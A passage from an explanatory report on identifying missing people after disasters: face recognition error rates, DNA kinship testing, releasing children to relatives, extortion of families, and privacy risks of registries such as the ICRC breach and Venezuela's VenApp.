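| Clearview in Ukraine | Anyone in its copies of public websites | No | Police, prosecutors, border guards and soldiers |
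| Israeli volunteers | People in footage of the attack | No | Volunteers, then the army |
| Gaza programme | People the army photographs or films | No | Military intelligence |

The Red Cross searches only its own collection, and under that rule it would have missed all 198 of the children whom prosecutors found on Russian social media. An organisation that cares about families can't dismiss that, and a national prosecutor looking for abducted children has a strong reason to use every public picture.

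The ICRC has a different reason to refuse. It can visit prisoners only if their captors let it in, and a government could shut out ICRC staff if it thought they were collecting face data for the enemy. If the captors have not released a prisoner's name, a visit may be the only way for his family to learn that he is alive.

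## How often is a match wrong, and what confirms it?

How often a match is wrong depends on the software, the photographs, and how many of the missing people are in the collection.

### Missed matches, false alarms and the threshold

Testers measure two error rates in a one-to-many search. The missed-match rate is the share of searches for people in the collection that fail to return the right person. The false alarm rate is the share of searches for people not in the collection that return somebody.

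The operator can reduce wrong matches by raising the threshold, the lowest similarity score that counts as a match, but the system will then miss more correct ones. Singh and Schuckers, in *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition*, compared pairs of children's photographs with an open-source program called MagFace. At a threshold of 0.45, the program wrongly matched 1 in 1,000 pairs of different children and correctly matched 95.5% of pairs showing the same child. At 0.56, it wrongly matched only 1 in 10,000 pairs of different children, but it correctly matched only 82.3% of pairs showing the same child.

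False alarms also become more common as the collection grows, because every extra face is another chance of a coincidence. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests face recognition software that companies submit to it. One of its scientists, Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, gives the standard formula. If f is the chance that the software matches two different people, and N is the number of faces in the collection, then

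false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f)^N

When the result is small, it is close to N × f. If f is one in a million and the collection has 500 faces, 1 search in 2,000 produces a false alarm. If f is 1 in 1,000, MagFace's looser setting, 39% of searches for a child who isn't among the 500 would return a wrong match. The formula treats a search as N separate comparisons, but Grother notes that some newer software keeps its false alarm rate roughly constant as the collection grows.

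Many systems use no threshold and return a fixed number of faces, such as the eight closest. Grother puts the false alarm rate of that design at 100%, because it returns eight candidates even when the missing person isn't in the collection. This suits searches where overlooking a match is worse than returning a wrong one, but people must then reject all the wrong candidates themselves. Grother also describes Clearview's approach, in which the operator searches with a high threshold first and can lower it if nothing comes back. Staff looking for a missing child's parents could do the same and treat any match that appears only at the lower threshold as a weaker lead.

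### What the NIST tests show

With good photographs, the best software makes very few errors. In 2024, NEC's software missed 0.15% of the people it should have found while raising one false alarm per 1,000 searches, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In 2026, when Grother searched for his own 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people, leading software ranked it first even when he searched with a picture of himself in full profile. Older software is much worse. Two programs from 2014 failed to match photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, but two recent ones matched them easily.

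Grother says a search with a recent leading program will always succeed if the person is in the database and the photograph there is not too old, unaltered and of reasonable quality, meaning a nearly frontal face with open eyes and good light. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) cautioned that its low error rates came mostly from excellent photographs of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Searches after a disaster meet few of these conditions. The family may have only a group snapshot, the mortuary picture may show closed eyes, and the person may not be in the database.

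Poor photographs can increase both false matches and missed matches. Grother shows an example of a face only 32 by 24 pixels in size that got a high score against a different person. Both error rates also rise as the head turns away from the camera. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), scores did not separate true matches from false ones for at least 5% of images. No threshold can sort those cases, so someone has to look for other evidence.

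### Children and ageing

Grother lists children, long-term ageing, injury and very poor photographs as the main causes of the errors that remain. In one NIST test, software from Clearview searched 1.6 million pictures of travellers for people first photographed at least ten years earlier. It missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys who had been in their early teens when first photographed. It was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60. Some other companies' software did much better with teenagers.

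Younger children change faster. Singh and Schuckers used photographs of children aged 3 to 18, taken every six months for up to eight years.

| Time between the two photographs | Children compared | Same-child pairs matched |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 323 | 98.5% |
| 4 years | 199 | 95.7% |
| 6 years | 146 | 87.2% |
| 8 years | 126 | 71.3% |

For children aged 3 to 5 in the first photograph, the rate fell as low as 63.1%. These results come from one program comparing pairs of pictures taken indoors in even light, so a search through thousands of snapshots would probably do worse.

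Ageing matters in a long search, such as the one for the Ukrainian children taken to Russia. Some of them have been gone for more than four years, and the matching rate in this study falls steeply after four years. After an earthquake it hardly matters for most families, because they have a picture of the child from the past few months.

### Who gets more false matches

The rates of missed matches and false matches both differ between groups of people, but for different reasons. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, missed matches depend strongly on photography. Poor lighting can hide the features of someone with dark skin, and a camera at the wrong height can make the face of someone very tall or short appear tilted. False match rates differ even when the pictures are excellent, because the software gives higher similarity scores to photos of two different people if they belong to certain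 groups. One possible cause is that developers trained it on too few faces from those groups.

NIST's 2019 study found more false matches among women, among East Asian and African people, and among the very young and the old, though the differences varied widely between programs. Grother reports that one program from 2023, tested at a single threshold, wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 pairs of young Kenyan women, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

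Suppose a search covers 100 people from the same group as the missing person, who isn't among them. At those rates, the formula above gives a 0.6% chance of at least one false match for the Polish men, 39% for the Kenyan women and 75% for the older Nigerian women.

This problem is worse in a disaster than at an international airport, because nearly everyone in a mortuary in Nepal or a shelter in Kenya comes from the same region. Airport travellers come from everywhere, so most comparisons are between people who look quite different. NIST warns that differences between groups grow when the affected group is both in the collection and among the people searched for. If a company chose its threshold using European faces, volunteers in Nairobi could get so many false alarms that they stop checking them. Grother advises operators to find out who falsely matches whom and to raise the threshold where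 necessary. Local volunteers could do this before a disaster, using photographs of a few hundred people who agree to take part.

Disasters can also leave whole families missing. Grother's data show that software often scores identical twins as the same person, and Apple warns that false matches on its Face ID phone lock are more likely among siblings and children under 13. If three sisters are missing, each might appear on the shortlists for the other two. Such a mistake would still bring the right family to the hospital, but staff could write the wrong name on a child's record or a grave.

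### A test on injured faces

Broach, Yong and colleagues tested commercial face recognition software for use in disasters in *Use of Facial Recognition Software to Identify Disaster Victims With Facial Injuries*, published in 2017 in *Disaster Medicine and Public Health Preparedness*. They photographed 106 volunteers before and after applying make-up that imitated facial wounds. They also collected pictures from the volunteers' albums, like those a family would bring.

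The software correctly matched the submitted pictures with the injured faces between 39% and 45% of the time. With the best-quality pictures, it was right more than 90% of the time in most situations. This suggests that the quality of the family's photograph can matter as much as the wound, so people collecting reports should ask for a sharp, frontal picture, such as an identity card photo, as well as the most recent one.

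The study's results can't be applied directly to the dead. Make-up leaves the shape of a face intact, whereas water, heat and time cause swelling and decay. The study also had only 106 volunteers, and a real collection with thousands of faces would contain more people who look alike. *Using DNA to Reunify Families Separated by Disasters*, a 2024 paper from the US National Academy of Medicine, still described the software's performance on the dead, the badly injured and growing children as unclear.

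### Five hundred missing people

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how the two error rates combine. Suppose families report 500 people missing, and 50 of them are in the collection of photographs from hospitals and mortuaries. Searchers run one search per missing person. Assume that when the software finds the right person, it returns no one else.

Suppose the software searches a database for 500 people with undamaged faces, and 50 of them are in it. If it finds 90% of those 50 and returns a false match for 1% of the other 450, it will identify 45 people correctly and return a stranger for 4 or 5 others.

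Suppose the system finds 40% of people with damaged faces, as in the 2017 study, but searchers have to lower the threshold so far that 10% of the other searches return a stranger. If 50 out of 500 searches have a correct match in the database, the system finds 20 people and returns a stranger in 45 of the other 450 searches.

| | Undamaged faces | Damaged faces |
|---|---|---|
| Right results | 45 | 20 |
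| Wrong results | 4.5 | 45 |
| Share of results that are right | 91% | 31% |
| People in the collection whom the search missed | 5 | 30 |
| Chance that someone with no result is in the collection | 1% | 7% |

In the second case, a result is more likely to be a stranger than the family's relative. The last row shows that "no result" also tells the family little. It lowers the chance that their relative is in the collection only from 10% to 7%, so they should keep looking.

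The share of matches that are correct also depends on how many of the missing people are in the collection. If only 5 of the 500 were there, the good software would find 4 or 5 of them and raise 5 false alarms, so about half its matches would be wrong. Collections often hold few of the missing in the first days, when the missing list grows quickly and hospitals have photographed few patients. A family therefore can't tell from a company's claim of "99% accuracy" how likely it is that the face on the screen is their son's.

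### Why human review helps less than it seems

Most systems rely on a person to check the results and reject the wrong ones. This is hard because the software shows the reviewer only the faces, out of thousands, that look most like the missing person. In a larger collection, the most similar stranger will look even more like the missing person.

Grother cites *Error rates in users of automatic face recognition software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), which reports an experiment on the kind of shortlist that passport offices use to catch fraud. Participants looked at candidates that software had picked from a large set of passport photographs and decided whether the target was among them. They made errors on more than half of the lists for adults and more than 60% of those for children. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specially trained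 face examiners did about 20 percentage points better.

Relatives may be the best reviewers, since people recognise familiar faces far better than strangers' faces. Microsoft's *A lost boy and a father's search* describes a Chinese boy with Down syndrome who could not speak and disappeared in Guangzhou in 2012, aged 14. In 2016 a charity used Microsoft's software to compare his picture with 13,000 photographs of children in shelters, and got a shortlist of 20. His father recognised him at once, and a DNA test confirmed the match. The boy had been living in a shelter about 24 miles from where he vanished. This is the company's own account of a success, but it shows how software can narrow the search, a relative can pick out the person and a separate test can confirm the match.

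Familiarity helps less when a face has changed. After a crash in Indiana in April 2006, officials confused two students, Laura Van Ryn, who had died, and Whitney Cerak, who was badly injured. Van Ryn's family sat beside Cerak's hospital bed for five weeks before the mistake was discovered, while Cerak's family held a funeral for the wrong woman. Cerak's bandages and swelling made the mistake easier, and so did officials telling the Van Ryns that she was their daughter. A shortlist of possible matches can mislead in a similar way, because a family that has been searching for days may accept the first face on it.

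Relatives also want certainty, and clothing can mislead them. In Nepal, three families claimed the same body, which was dressed in a police uniform. The uniform was weaker evidence than it seemed, because 29 police officers had gone missing together at the border post of Timure.

In the example with damaged faces, suppose reviewers accept 90% of the right results and reject 70% of the wrong ones. They would accept 18 right results and 13 or 14 wrong ones, so about 57% of the accepted matches would be right, up from 31% before review. Burying a body or handing over a child on that basis would still be reckless.

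A few practices would make review more reliable. Staff can ask the family about scars, tattoos, clothing and dental work before showing them any pictures, so that the pictures don't influence the description. They can hide the scores and tell the family plainly that the right person may not be on the list. They can also look for differences that rule out a match, which Grother counts among people's advantages over software. For example, a mole in one clear picture that is missing from another can exclude a candidate, however similar the faces look.

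Officials have returned the wrong bodies because they skipped confirmation. In May 2003, 62 Spanish soldiers died when their plane crashed in Turkey. Spanish officers hurried the identification to get the coffins home for a state funeral, and 30 of the bodies went to the wrong families. DNA tests later revealed the errors, and a Spanish court convicted the general who led the identification.

### How DNA weighs a claim of kinship

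Fingerprints and dental records can confirm an identity only if someone recorded them before the disaster, but DNA can confirm it through a living relative. According to *Using DNA to Reunify Families Separated by Disasters*, DNA is the only biometric method that can show that two people are related, so it can test an adult's claim that an unidentified toddler is theirs.

Laboratories usually examine places in the genome where a short sequence repeats, because the number of repeats differs between people. American laboratories commonly use 20 such places. Everyone has two copies of each, one from each parent. The repeats don't determine a person's looks or health.

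Suppose that at one of these places a girl in hospital has 12 repeats on one copy and 15 on the other, and a woman who says she is her mother has 15 and 17. Suppose also that 10% of all copies in the population have 15 repeats. If the woman is the mother, there is a one-half chance that she passed on her 15, and the 12 came from the father. If she is unrelated to the girl, the 15 could have come from either parent, with a 10% chance each time, and the 12 from the other. How common the 12 is affects both calculations equally and cancels out, which leaves

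0.5 ÷ (2 × 0.1) = 2.5

The result is therefore 2.5 times as likely if the woman is the mother as if she is a stranger, a figure called the likelihood ratio. Laboratories multiply the ratios for different places, as record-matching software does with those for names and birth years. Ten places like this one give about 9,500, fifteen give about 930,000, and all twenty give about 91 million. A stranger would usually share no repeat number with the girl at several of the places, which would almost rule her out as the biological mother.

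How convincing a ratio is depends on how many families it could point to. Suppose a body could belong to any one of 4,000 families, roughly the number of people who died in the Nepal flood. Before the test, the odds that it belongs to a particular family are 1 to 3,999. A likelihood ratio of 10,000 changes the odds to

10,000 ÷ 3,999 ≈ 2.5

or a probability of about 71%. A ratio of one million gives odds of 250 to 1, or about 99.6%.

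A match with a ratio of 10,000 can still be wrong, because an unrelated family can reach that ratio by chance up to once in 10,000 comparisons. Comparing the 1,367 sets of remains that Nepal's police had counted by September with 4,000 families takes about 5.5 million comparisons, which could produce up to 550 coincidental matches at that ratio. At a ratio of one million, there would be at most five or six.

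If a laboratory can read only ten places in the DNA of a bone that has lain in water for weeks, the result may be too weak to settle an identity by itself, but other evidence can make up the difference. Suppose a face search produces a shortlist of ten families with a 50% chance that the right one is among them, so each has a 5% chance. The odds for each family are 1 to 19, and a DNA likelihood ratio of 10,000 raises them to about 526 to 1, or 99.8%. Even a poor face match can therefore help a laboratory, so long as nobody treats it as the confirmation.

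The strength of the test also depends on which relatives are alive. The 20 places are always informative for a parent and child, usually for full siblings, and only sometimes for half-siblings or a grandparent and grandchild. Two sisters may inherit different copies from their parents at any one place, so a mismatch there doesn't rule out that they are sisters. When a disaster has killed both parents, a laboratory may need samples from several relatives.

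### Delays, cost and family secrets

DNA testing can take far longer than a hospital can keep a child or a mortuary can keep a body. According to the paper on reuniting families, traditional laboratory analysis can take months or even years. After the flood in Nepal, the first results took months. Two weeks after the flood, The Kathmandu Post described Purna Prasad Adhikari, who had looked for his son, one of the missing police officers, in police stations, hospitals and government offices across several districts. By the time he gave a blood sample, he no longer expected to find his son alive.

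Portable "rapid DNA" machines can give a result in a few hours. The machines and their chemicals cost more than an ordinary laboratory's, but the paper argues that faster answers can save money on storing bodies, housing children and investigating cases. It gives no prices, so an aid agency can't use it to judge whether it could afford to test everyone. Testing only the cases that staff can't settle by other means would cost less. After Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, more than 5,000 children were separated from their parents, and reuniting them through documents and investigation took over six months. Many of those cases didn't need DNA, but rapid testing might have shortened the wait for children too young to give their names.

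A family can also receive the wrong remains even when the laboratory makes no error. After the Air India crash in Ahmedabad in June 2025, Indian authorities used DNA to identify victims, but a lawyer for British families said at least two coffins sent to Britain contained the wrong or mixed remains. Testing a second sample from the coffin before release would catch such mistakes.

A DNA test can also reveal what a family doesn't know or has chosen not to discuss. A man waiting to take home a girl he has raised since birth may learn that he is not her biological father. The paper on reuniting families recommends searching a database of children against a database of relatives instead of testing one named adult against one child. That search reports the pairs that match, so it doesn't directly state that a particular man is not the father. A father who gets no match may still work out why.

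The same paper says DNA can expose traffickers who falsely claim to be a child's relatives, but also that a lack of genetic kinship should never by itself disprove a stated relationship. Both can be right because the test detects only biological kinship. A mismatch shows that a woman's claim to have given birth to a child is probably false, but it is no evidence against someone who says she adopted or raised the child. After a mismatch, staff should speak to neighbours and check legal papers before they refuse to let the child go home.

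### When can a hospital release a child?

The best-known disputed child of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami was a baby boy found alive in Kalmunai, on Sri Lanka's east coast. The hospital called him "Baby 81" because he was its 81st admission. Newspapers around the world reported that nine couples had claimed him, but only one couple pursued the claim in court. The judge ordered a DNA test, which showed that they were his parents. They waited weeks for the test and got him back in February 2005, about seven weeks after the tsunami.

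Staff at the Miguel Pérez Carreño Hospital in Caracas faced the same problem after the earthquakes of June 2026. *Venezuela earthquakes reveal a child protection system unprepared for disaster* (González and de Freitas, 2026) reports that staff photographed the rescued children and asked those who could speak to give their own names, their parents' names and the place where rescuers had found them. Staff wrote the answers on the children's arms in permanent marker in case other records were lost. They said they mostly relied on common sense. Their one firm instruction was to hand a child over only to a relative with papers showing the relationship.

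The rule is easy to apply on a crowded ward and stops a stranger from walking out with a child. But a birth certificate proves only that a certain woman is the mother of a certain boy, so staff also need a photograph, a distinguishing mark or the child's own account to show that he is the boy in the bed. Even a relative with genuine papers, such as an uncle, may be someone the parents would never trust with the child, or the parents may be looking for the child at another hospital.

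The rule is hardest on families whose papers are under the rubble. They have often lost the most, and may have no home to return to for a replacement. González and de Freitas don't describe what hospital staff did in such cases. A workable approach is to allow contact before deciding custody, so that a mother without papers can sit with her child under supervision from the first hour while staff check her claim.

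Several kinds of evidence can replace a lost document:

- Official copies of the birth record, or school and vaccination records that name the parents, which an office outside the disaster area may hold.
- Photographs of the adult and child together, taken over several years. Old messages sent to other relatives are harder to fake than pictures that exist only on one phone.
- Separate interviews with the adult and the child about things an outsider wouldn't know, such as a pet's name or who sleeps in which room.
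- A teacher, doctor or neighbour who knows the family and whose own identity staff can check.
- A DNA test, if doubt remains and the adult claims to be a biological relative.

Staff should keep at least one detail, such as a birthmark, out of anything they publish about the child, because an impostor can learn the answers to staff's questions from an online notice that gives the child's name, clothes and scars. The child's reaction is useful evidence but can mislead. A frightened toddler may cling to any adult who is kind, and the Chinese boy found in the shelter did not recognise his father at first.

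A nurse shouldn't have to make this decision alone. On 27 June 2026, three days after the earthquakes, Venezuela's national children's council, IDENNA, ordered hospitals to treat children who had no papers or guardian and to send each child's details to its central office within 12 hours. Under a notice at another Caracas hospital, staff had to refer every case involving a child to IDENNA and the municipal child protection council. The orders did not reach everyone at once. An intensive care doctor at a third hospital told the reporters about a teenage girl there without her parents, whose name was missing from the health ministry's patient database.

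Waiting also does harm. The paper on reuniting families stresses that even a short separation can hurt a child, and strict document requirements can prolong it for weeks. But staff can end a delay by releasing the child the next day, whereas they may never find a child they handed to a trafficker. When they release a child, they should record who took them, check that person's identity and address, and visit within days so they have a chance to discover a mistake while they still know where the child is.

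## Who can be harmed by the search?

A search can hurt people even when every match is correct. A family that publishes a photograph of a missing son shows it to criminals as well as to people who may have seen him. Hackers can copy a database that aid workers built to reunite families. A government that collects reports of missing people can use those reports to look for its opponents.

The evidence for these harms is uneven. Police and aid organisations in several countries have described criminals extorting money from missing people's relatives. The concern that a violent partner could use a disaster registry to find someone is based mostly on reasoning about what could happen.

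### Extortion of families

Relatives who advertise a missing person usually give a photograph, a name, the place where the person was last seen, and a phone number, which is all an extortionist needs. The ICRC says in its August 2026 leaflet *Rutas de atención a familiares de personas desaparecidas en Venezuela* that relatives of the missing often get extortion calls from people who use altered photographs, details from social media and other public information. It advises families who publish appeals to be wary of anyone who then asks for money or more personal details, but doesn't tell them to stop publishing.

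Madres en Lucha por tu Regreso a Casa, a Mexican association of mothers searching for their children, reported at least three cases of extortion with fake images among its members in one week of October 2026, according to Calibre800's *MADRES BUSCADORAS ALERTAN POR EXTORSIONES CON IMAGENES FALSAS DE DESAPARECIDOS* (2026). The criminals took photographs and details from search notices on social media and used AI to make pictures that seemed to show the missing person in a terrible condition. They sent the pictures to the family or the association, demanded money, and named a place where they would supposedly hand the person over.

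The association told families that AI images always have visible flaws, such as extra fingers, lifeless eyes or skin like plastic. That advice is risky, because current software rarely makes these mistakes, and a mother who counts five normal fingers may decide that the picture is real. Its advice not to pay anyone is sounder, because no legitimate authority makes a relative's return depend on a payment. Families can also ask the caller for a detail they have never published, such as a childhood scar. Publishing a worse photograph would be a poor defence, because the sharp, frontal picture that is easiest to fake also works best for face recognition.

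The FBI warned of the same crime in the United States in 2021, in *Scammers Target Families Who Post Missing Persons on Social Media*. Its *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims* (2025) describes criminals who claim by text message to have kidnapped someone and send altered photographs as proof. KSL NewsRadio's *FBI warns of scammers posing as kidnappers* (2025) reports that people who have posted about a missing relative are among those most at risk. These warnings show that the crime happens in several countries, but they give little idea of how many families have paid.

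Families can be desperate enough to act on weak evidence. On 22 July 2026, four weeks after the Venezuelan earthquakes, a false report spread on social media that three people were alive in the ruins of a housing complex in La Guaira. Relatives of the missing ran there, according to AFP's *Familias de desaparecidos sufren por noticias falsas tras terremotos en Venezuela* (2026). Naiti Sarria, who was looking for her 74-year-old mother-in-law, told the agency that such reports gave people hope even though they knew the rescue was impossible. Someone that desperate may well pay a stranger who sends a picture.

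The advice never to pay is also harder to follow where people expect demands for money. Na'a (2026), in *Terremotos en Venezuela*, reported that victims' relatives said they had been asked for up to 450 dollars for the release of a body. A family that believes this is normal has less reason to suspect a caller who asks for a similar amount.

### What a public list shows to the wrong person

A list of missing people mostly exposes those searching for them, because it carries the searchers' phone numbers, while a list of people who have been found can reveal which shelter or hospital they are in. Someone who has left a violent partner is therefore in more danger from a shelter's register than from a missing-person poster, although the poster may still reveal which town she moved to.

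In 2013 the American privacy group EPIC objected to a proposal by the US National Institutes of Health to reunite relatives separated in a disaster using a registry called People Locator and an app called ReUnite. Anyone could enter details about somebody else, and the public could read them. The registry stored each person's name, location, date of birth, address and photographs, as well as race, religion and state of health.

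EPIC asked the agency to collect only relevant information and to control who could see it. It also asked for data quality standards, a deletion schedule, and rules for sharing the data with third parties such as Google. Sharing rules matter because registries copy entries from one another, so an agency that removes a name from its own site can't be sure every copy is gone.

The objection to storing religion is strong because religion mainly helps to identify members of small minorities, who are often the people with most to fear from a public list. Under the matching method described earlier, agreement on a field counts for more when few strangers share it. If 80% of a town has the same religion, agreement multiplies the odds of a match by at most 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, which barely helps. If only 2% of the town shares a person's religion, agreement can multiply the odds by up to 50. There is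 a better reason to include health, since "unconscious, in intensive care" explains why someone hasn't called. But a relative can learn that from the hospital after a match, so it doesn't need to be public.

EPIC's summary of its objections describes a risk but gives no example of a survivor whom the system harmed. The lack of examples proves little about whether anyone was harmed, because a woman whose former husband finds her at a shelter may never learn how he did it, and the police may record an assault without asking which website he used.

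Political persecution through published lists is better documented, though the lists weren't of missing people. After Venezuela's disputed presidential election of July 2024, Telegram channels published the names, photographs, addresses and identity numbers of supposed opposition supporters. *Watch the Watchers* (Azpúrua and Puyosa, 2026), a study of surveillance in Venezuela, concludes that this information made it easier to arrest and harass those people and their families. A registry of the missing can contain much of the same information, and the people who run it can't control who copies it.

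Evidence that children were abducted after the 2026 earthquakes in Venezuela is thin and disputed. *Alertan presuntos secuestros de menores tras terremotos en Venezuela* (Panamericana Televisión, 2026) reports that in early July families and organisations alleged that children had disappeared in the disaster zones. In August Venezuela's investigative police, the CICPC, denied that anyone had abducted children but warned of the risk of trafficking in the camps (Solórzano, 2026, *Cicpc desmiente raptos infantiles y alerta sobre trata tras sismos*). Outsiders can't easily check the denial because the government has published no list of missing people. A public list of children would make checking easier, but it would also show traffickers which children were alone.

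### How publishing names shortened the list in Atami

The best case for publishing names comes from the Japanese town of Atami. At about 10:30 on 3 July 2021, a mudslide hit a strip of the Izusan district about 1 km long and up to 120 metres wide. Officials first said about 20 people were unaccounted for. The mayor then explained that this figure counted only people someone had enquired about, according to Jiji Press' *被害130棟、捜索難航 2人死亡、安否確認急ぐ* (2021). The town's register showed 215 residents in the affected area. By 18:00 on 4 July, officials had confirmed that 68 of them were safe, leaving 147 unaccounted for.

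Many of the flats and houses were second homes or holiday lets (AP, 2021), so a registered resident might have been somewhere else. Staff kept reducing the number of people unaccounted for, but they still couldn't tell searchers whom to look for. Early on 5 July the prefecture decided to publish the remaining names, and at 20:30 it released 64 of them. By the next morning it had confirmed that 41 of those people were safe, according to its policy on naming disaster victims, *災害時における被災者の氏名等公表方針* (Shizuoka Prefecture, 2022).

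| Time in July 2021 | People not confirmed safe | What the number was based on |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July | About 20 | Enquiries and local reports |
| 4 July, 18:00 | 147 | The register of residents |
| 5 July, 20:30 | 64 | The names the prefecture published |
| 6 July, 20:00 | 22 | Replies from the people named and their acquaintances |

The last figure comes from Shizuoka Prefecture's *熱海伊豆山地区の土石流の発生について（第10報）* (2021), a situation report. By then 44 of the 64 had turned out to be alive, and the prefecture had learned of two other missing people who weren't on the residents' register, which left 22 missing (64 − 44 + 2). At the end of December the death toll was 26 and one person was still missing, according to Shizuoka Prefecture's *熱海市伊豆山で発生した土石流災害と静岡県の初動対応について* (2022).

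Some of the 44 would have got in touch without publication, but 41 people in one night is fast, considering that staff had already removed the easier cases. It also compares well with Maui, where about a quarter of the 388 people named came forward within a day. The Atami list started with residents of one small area, while the Maui list came from worried callers and included people who had not been near the fire.

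Shizuoka Prefecture's policy of 12 November 2021, *災害時における安否不明者の氏名等の公表について（方針）*, made it normal practice to publish the names of people unaccounted for in a disaster. The prefecture publishes names even when its information is uncertain, because doing so brings in information that corrects the list. The aim is to direct rescuers in roughly the first 72 hours, when missing people are more likely to be alive, and to spare families needless worry.

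The prefecture bases publication on a rule that lets it disclose personal information when this is clearly in the person's interest, unless disclosure would unfairly harm that person or someone else. Its 2022 document lists victims of domestic violence and stalking, and people who might face public abuse, as examples of those who could be harmed.

This exception protects only people whom officials know to be at risk, so it works better for a short list than a long one. If one person in 200 were hiding from somebody, a list of 64 names would have about a 27% chance of including at least one of them, and a clerk could check every name against police and social services records in an evening. A registry of 40,000 names would include about 200 people in hiding. The Venezuelan volunteers who ran lists of that size had no official records to check, and anyone could add an entry by filling in a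 form.

Atami's list also revealed less than many registries do. It showed where the missing people had lived, not where they were, and a resident could reply to the authorities without telling the public where she was staying. The case is therefore good evidence for publishing short official lists of missing people, but it provides little evidence on whether to publish a shelter's register.

### The 2022 breach of Red Cross tracing data

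Data that an organization keeps private can still be exposed if someone breaks in. In January 2022 the ICRC discovered that hackers had broken into servers holding tracing data from its own work and from more than 60 national societies. The hackers had access to the data of more than 500,000 people, according to the ICRC's *Restoring Family Links while respecting privacy* (2024).

In February 2022, the ICRC reported that the hackers had broken in on 9 November 2021, ten weeks before staff noticed. They used a known flaw in a login module that the ICRC had not patched in time, although a fix was available. They then posed as legitimate users and administrators, which let them read the data even though it was encrypted. They had written some of their code specifically for the ICRC's servers, which suggests that they targeted it deliberately. The ICRC did not name a culprit and said it had no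 evidence at the time that anyone had published or sold the information.

The ICRC took the servers down and had to rebuild the systems. Tracing slowed drastically around the world, and the effects lasted for months. The ICRC doesn't say how many families waited longer, but in 2025 it established the fate of about 550 people a week. At that pace, a slowdown of a few months would delay thousands of answers.

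Staff then had to work out whose data the hackers had reached and how to tell them. They used public announcements, phone calls, visits, letters and emails, depending on the place. Telling people could be dangerous, since a letter from the Red Cross might reveal to a landlord or a soldier that the recipient was looking for a relative on the other side of a war. The ICRC acknowledges that the breach also damaged people's trust in the organization, which harms later searches too.

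The documented damage was to the tracing service and to trust in it. The worst fear was that an army or a trafficker would use the list to find someone, but no such case is publicly known. The fear is still reasonable, because tracing files can show who is in detention, which children are alone and where families have fled. A leaked family tie can endanger a person for longer than a leaked address, because he can move house but can't change the fact that he has a brother in an enemy army.

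Before the systems came back online, the ICRC added a second login step and software for detecting intruders, and outside specialists tested the systems by trying to break in. In June 2022 the Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations also adopted a resolution calling for special protection of humanitarian data. But in a 2024 survey, half of them reported low compliance with their own data protection code and 2% reported none. Full compliance had risen from 1.3% to 5%. The organisations assessed themselves, so actual compliance may be lower.

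The ICRC breach is a warning for volunteer registries, which hold similar information but have far fewer people to guard it. Jorge Bastidas put his Venezuelan registry online within hours of the earthquakes, which was the right priority for finding survivors. Keeping tens of thousands of files safe for months is a different job, and the ICRC failed to do it even with professional staff and a data protection code dating from 2015.

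### VenApp

The authority that collects the data can also use it to harm people. On 25 June 2026, the day after the earthquakes, Venezuela's interim president, Delcy Rodríguez, told people to report missing relatives and damaged homes through the government's app, VenApp. The app was linked directly to the Estado Mayor, or general staff, according to CiudadCCS's *VenApp activa plataforma para atender reportes de emergencia* (2026). Two years earlier, the government had promoted the same app as a way to report protesters.

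VenApp began as a tool for monitoring whether ruling-party supporters voted in 2021, according to Azpúrua and Puyosa. The government opened it to the public in 2022 as a messaging service and relaunched it in 2023 for reporting power cuts and other failures. The changes were easy because the app runs on a commercial platform that a Panamanian company adapts for different clients. Immediately after the July 2024 election, it gained a function for reporting protests and people who had worked for the opposition. In October 2025, President Nicolás Maduro asked for a new function to let citizens report "everything they see, everything they hear", according to the EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency.

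VenApp's reporting categories included suspicious persons, disruption of public order and spreading false information. The reports went to the armed forces, militia units and local defence committees, and the app repeatedly asked users to share their location. Azpúrua and Puyosa describe the app as one of several sources for Operation Knock Knock, a campaign of door-to-door arrests that the authorities relaunched on 29 July 2024. Amnesty International (2024) cited human rights groups' reports of thousands of arrests and more than a dozen deaths in the wider crackdown. After a public outcry, VenApp disappeared from the Google and Apple app stores.

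American forces removed Maduro on 3 January 2026, and Rodríguez was in charge by the time of the earthquakes. Azpúrua and Puyosa found in March that the surveillance systems were still working under the new leader, which weakens the case for trusting the app again. The government has since begun using the app for aid too. In July it was inviting reports of irregularities in the distribution of supplies, according to Aray (2026), in *VenApp*.

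The use of VenApp against protesters is well documented. People fear it could also be used against families searching after the earthquakes, but no public evidence connects a missing-person report to an arrest. The fear is understandable. Suppose an opposition organiser had been living quietly with a cousin in La Guaira since 2024. If someone reported him missing, the government would learn where he had been on 24 June, who had sheltered him and how to reach his relatives. If he had survived, the report might lead the police to him.

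Sources disagree about what else the app records. According to the Latin Times, the Venezuelan organisation Redes Ayuda warned in 2022 that VenApp collected identity numbers and home addresses and passed data directly to the authorities. Azpúrua and Puyosa write that the app doesn't directly ask for identity data. Both may be right, since the app has changed often. Azpúrua and Puyosa also found advertising trackers in it that carried Google and Facebook identifiers, so a report might leave traces outside the government too. Because the app is no longer in the official stores, anyone who installs it by hand could get an altered copy.

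Fear can harm a search even if the government never misuses a report, because people who distrust the app won't file reports. The number of people who used VenApp to report someone missing is unknown. The government published no count of missing people from the app, and in October BBC News Mundo reported that there was no official channel for reporting the missing. VenApp had offered one in the first days, so either the BBC report was wrong, or the function had closed by October, or so few people had used it that families didn't count it as a channel.

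The government had a reason to reuse VenApp, since some people already had it and it could send a location with each report. But Bastidas built a separate registry in four and a half hours. A new service run by the health ministry or the Red Cross would have taken the government very little time to set up, and people with reason to fear the army might have used it.

Families looking for detainees have no such alternative. According to the ICRC leaflet, relatives who want to know whether someone is in custody should write to the police or military body they suspect, giving the missing person's details and their own. The organisation that might be holding the person then learns who is looking for them. That risk is hard to avoid because only the captor knows whether the person is in custody.

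### Refugee data that reached Myanmar

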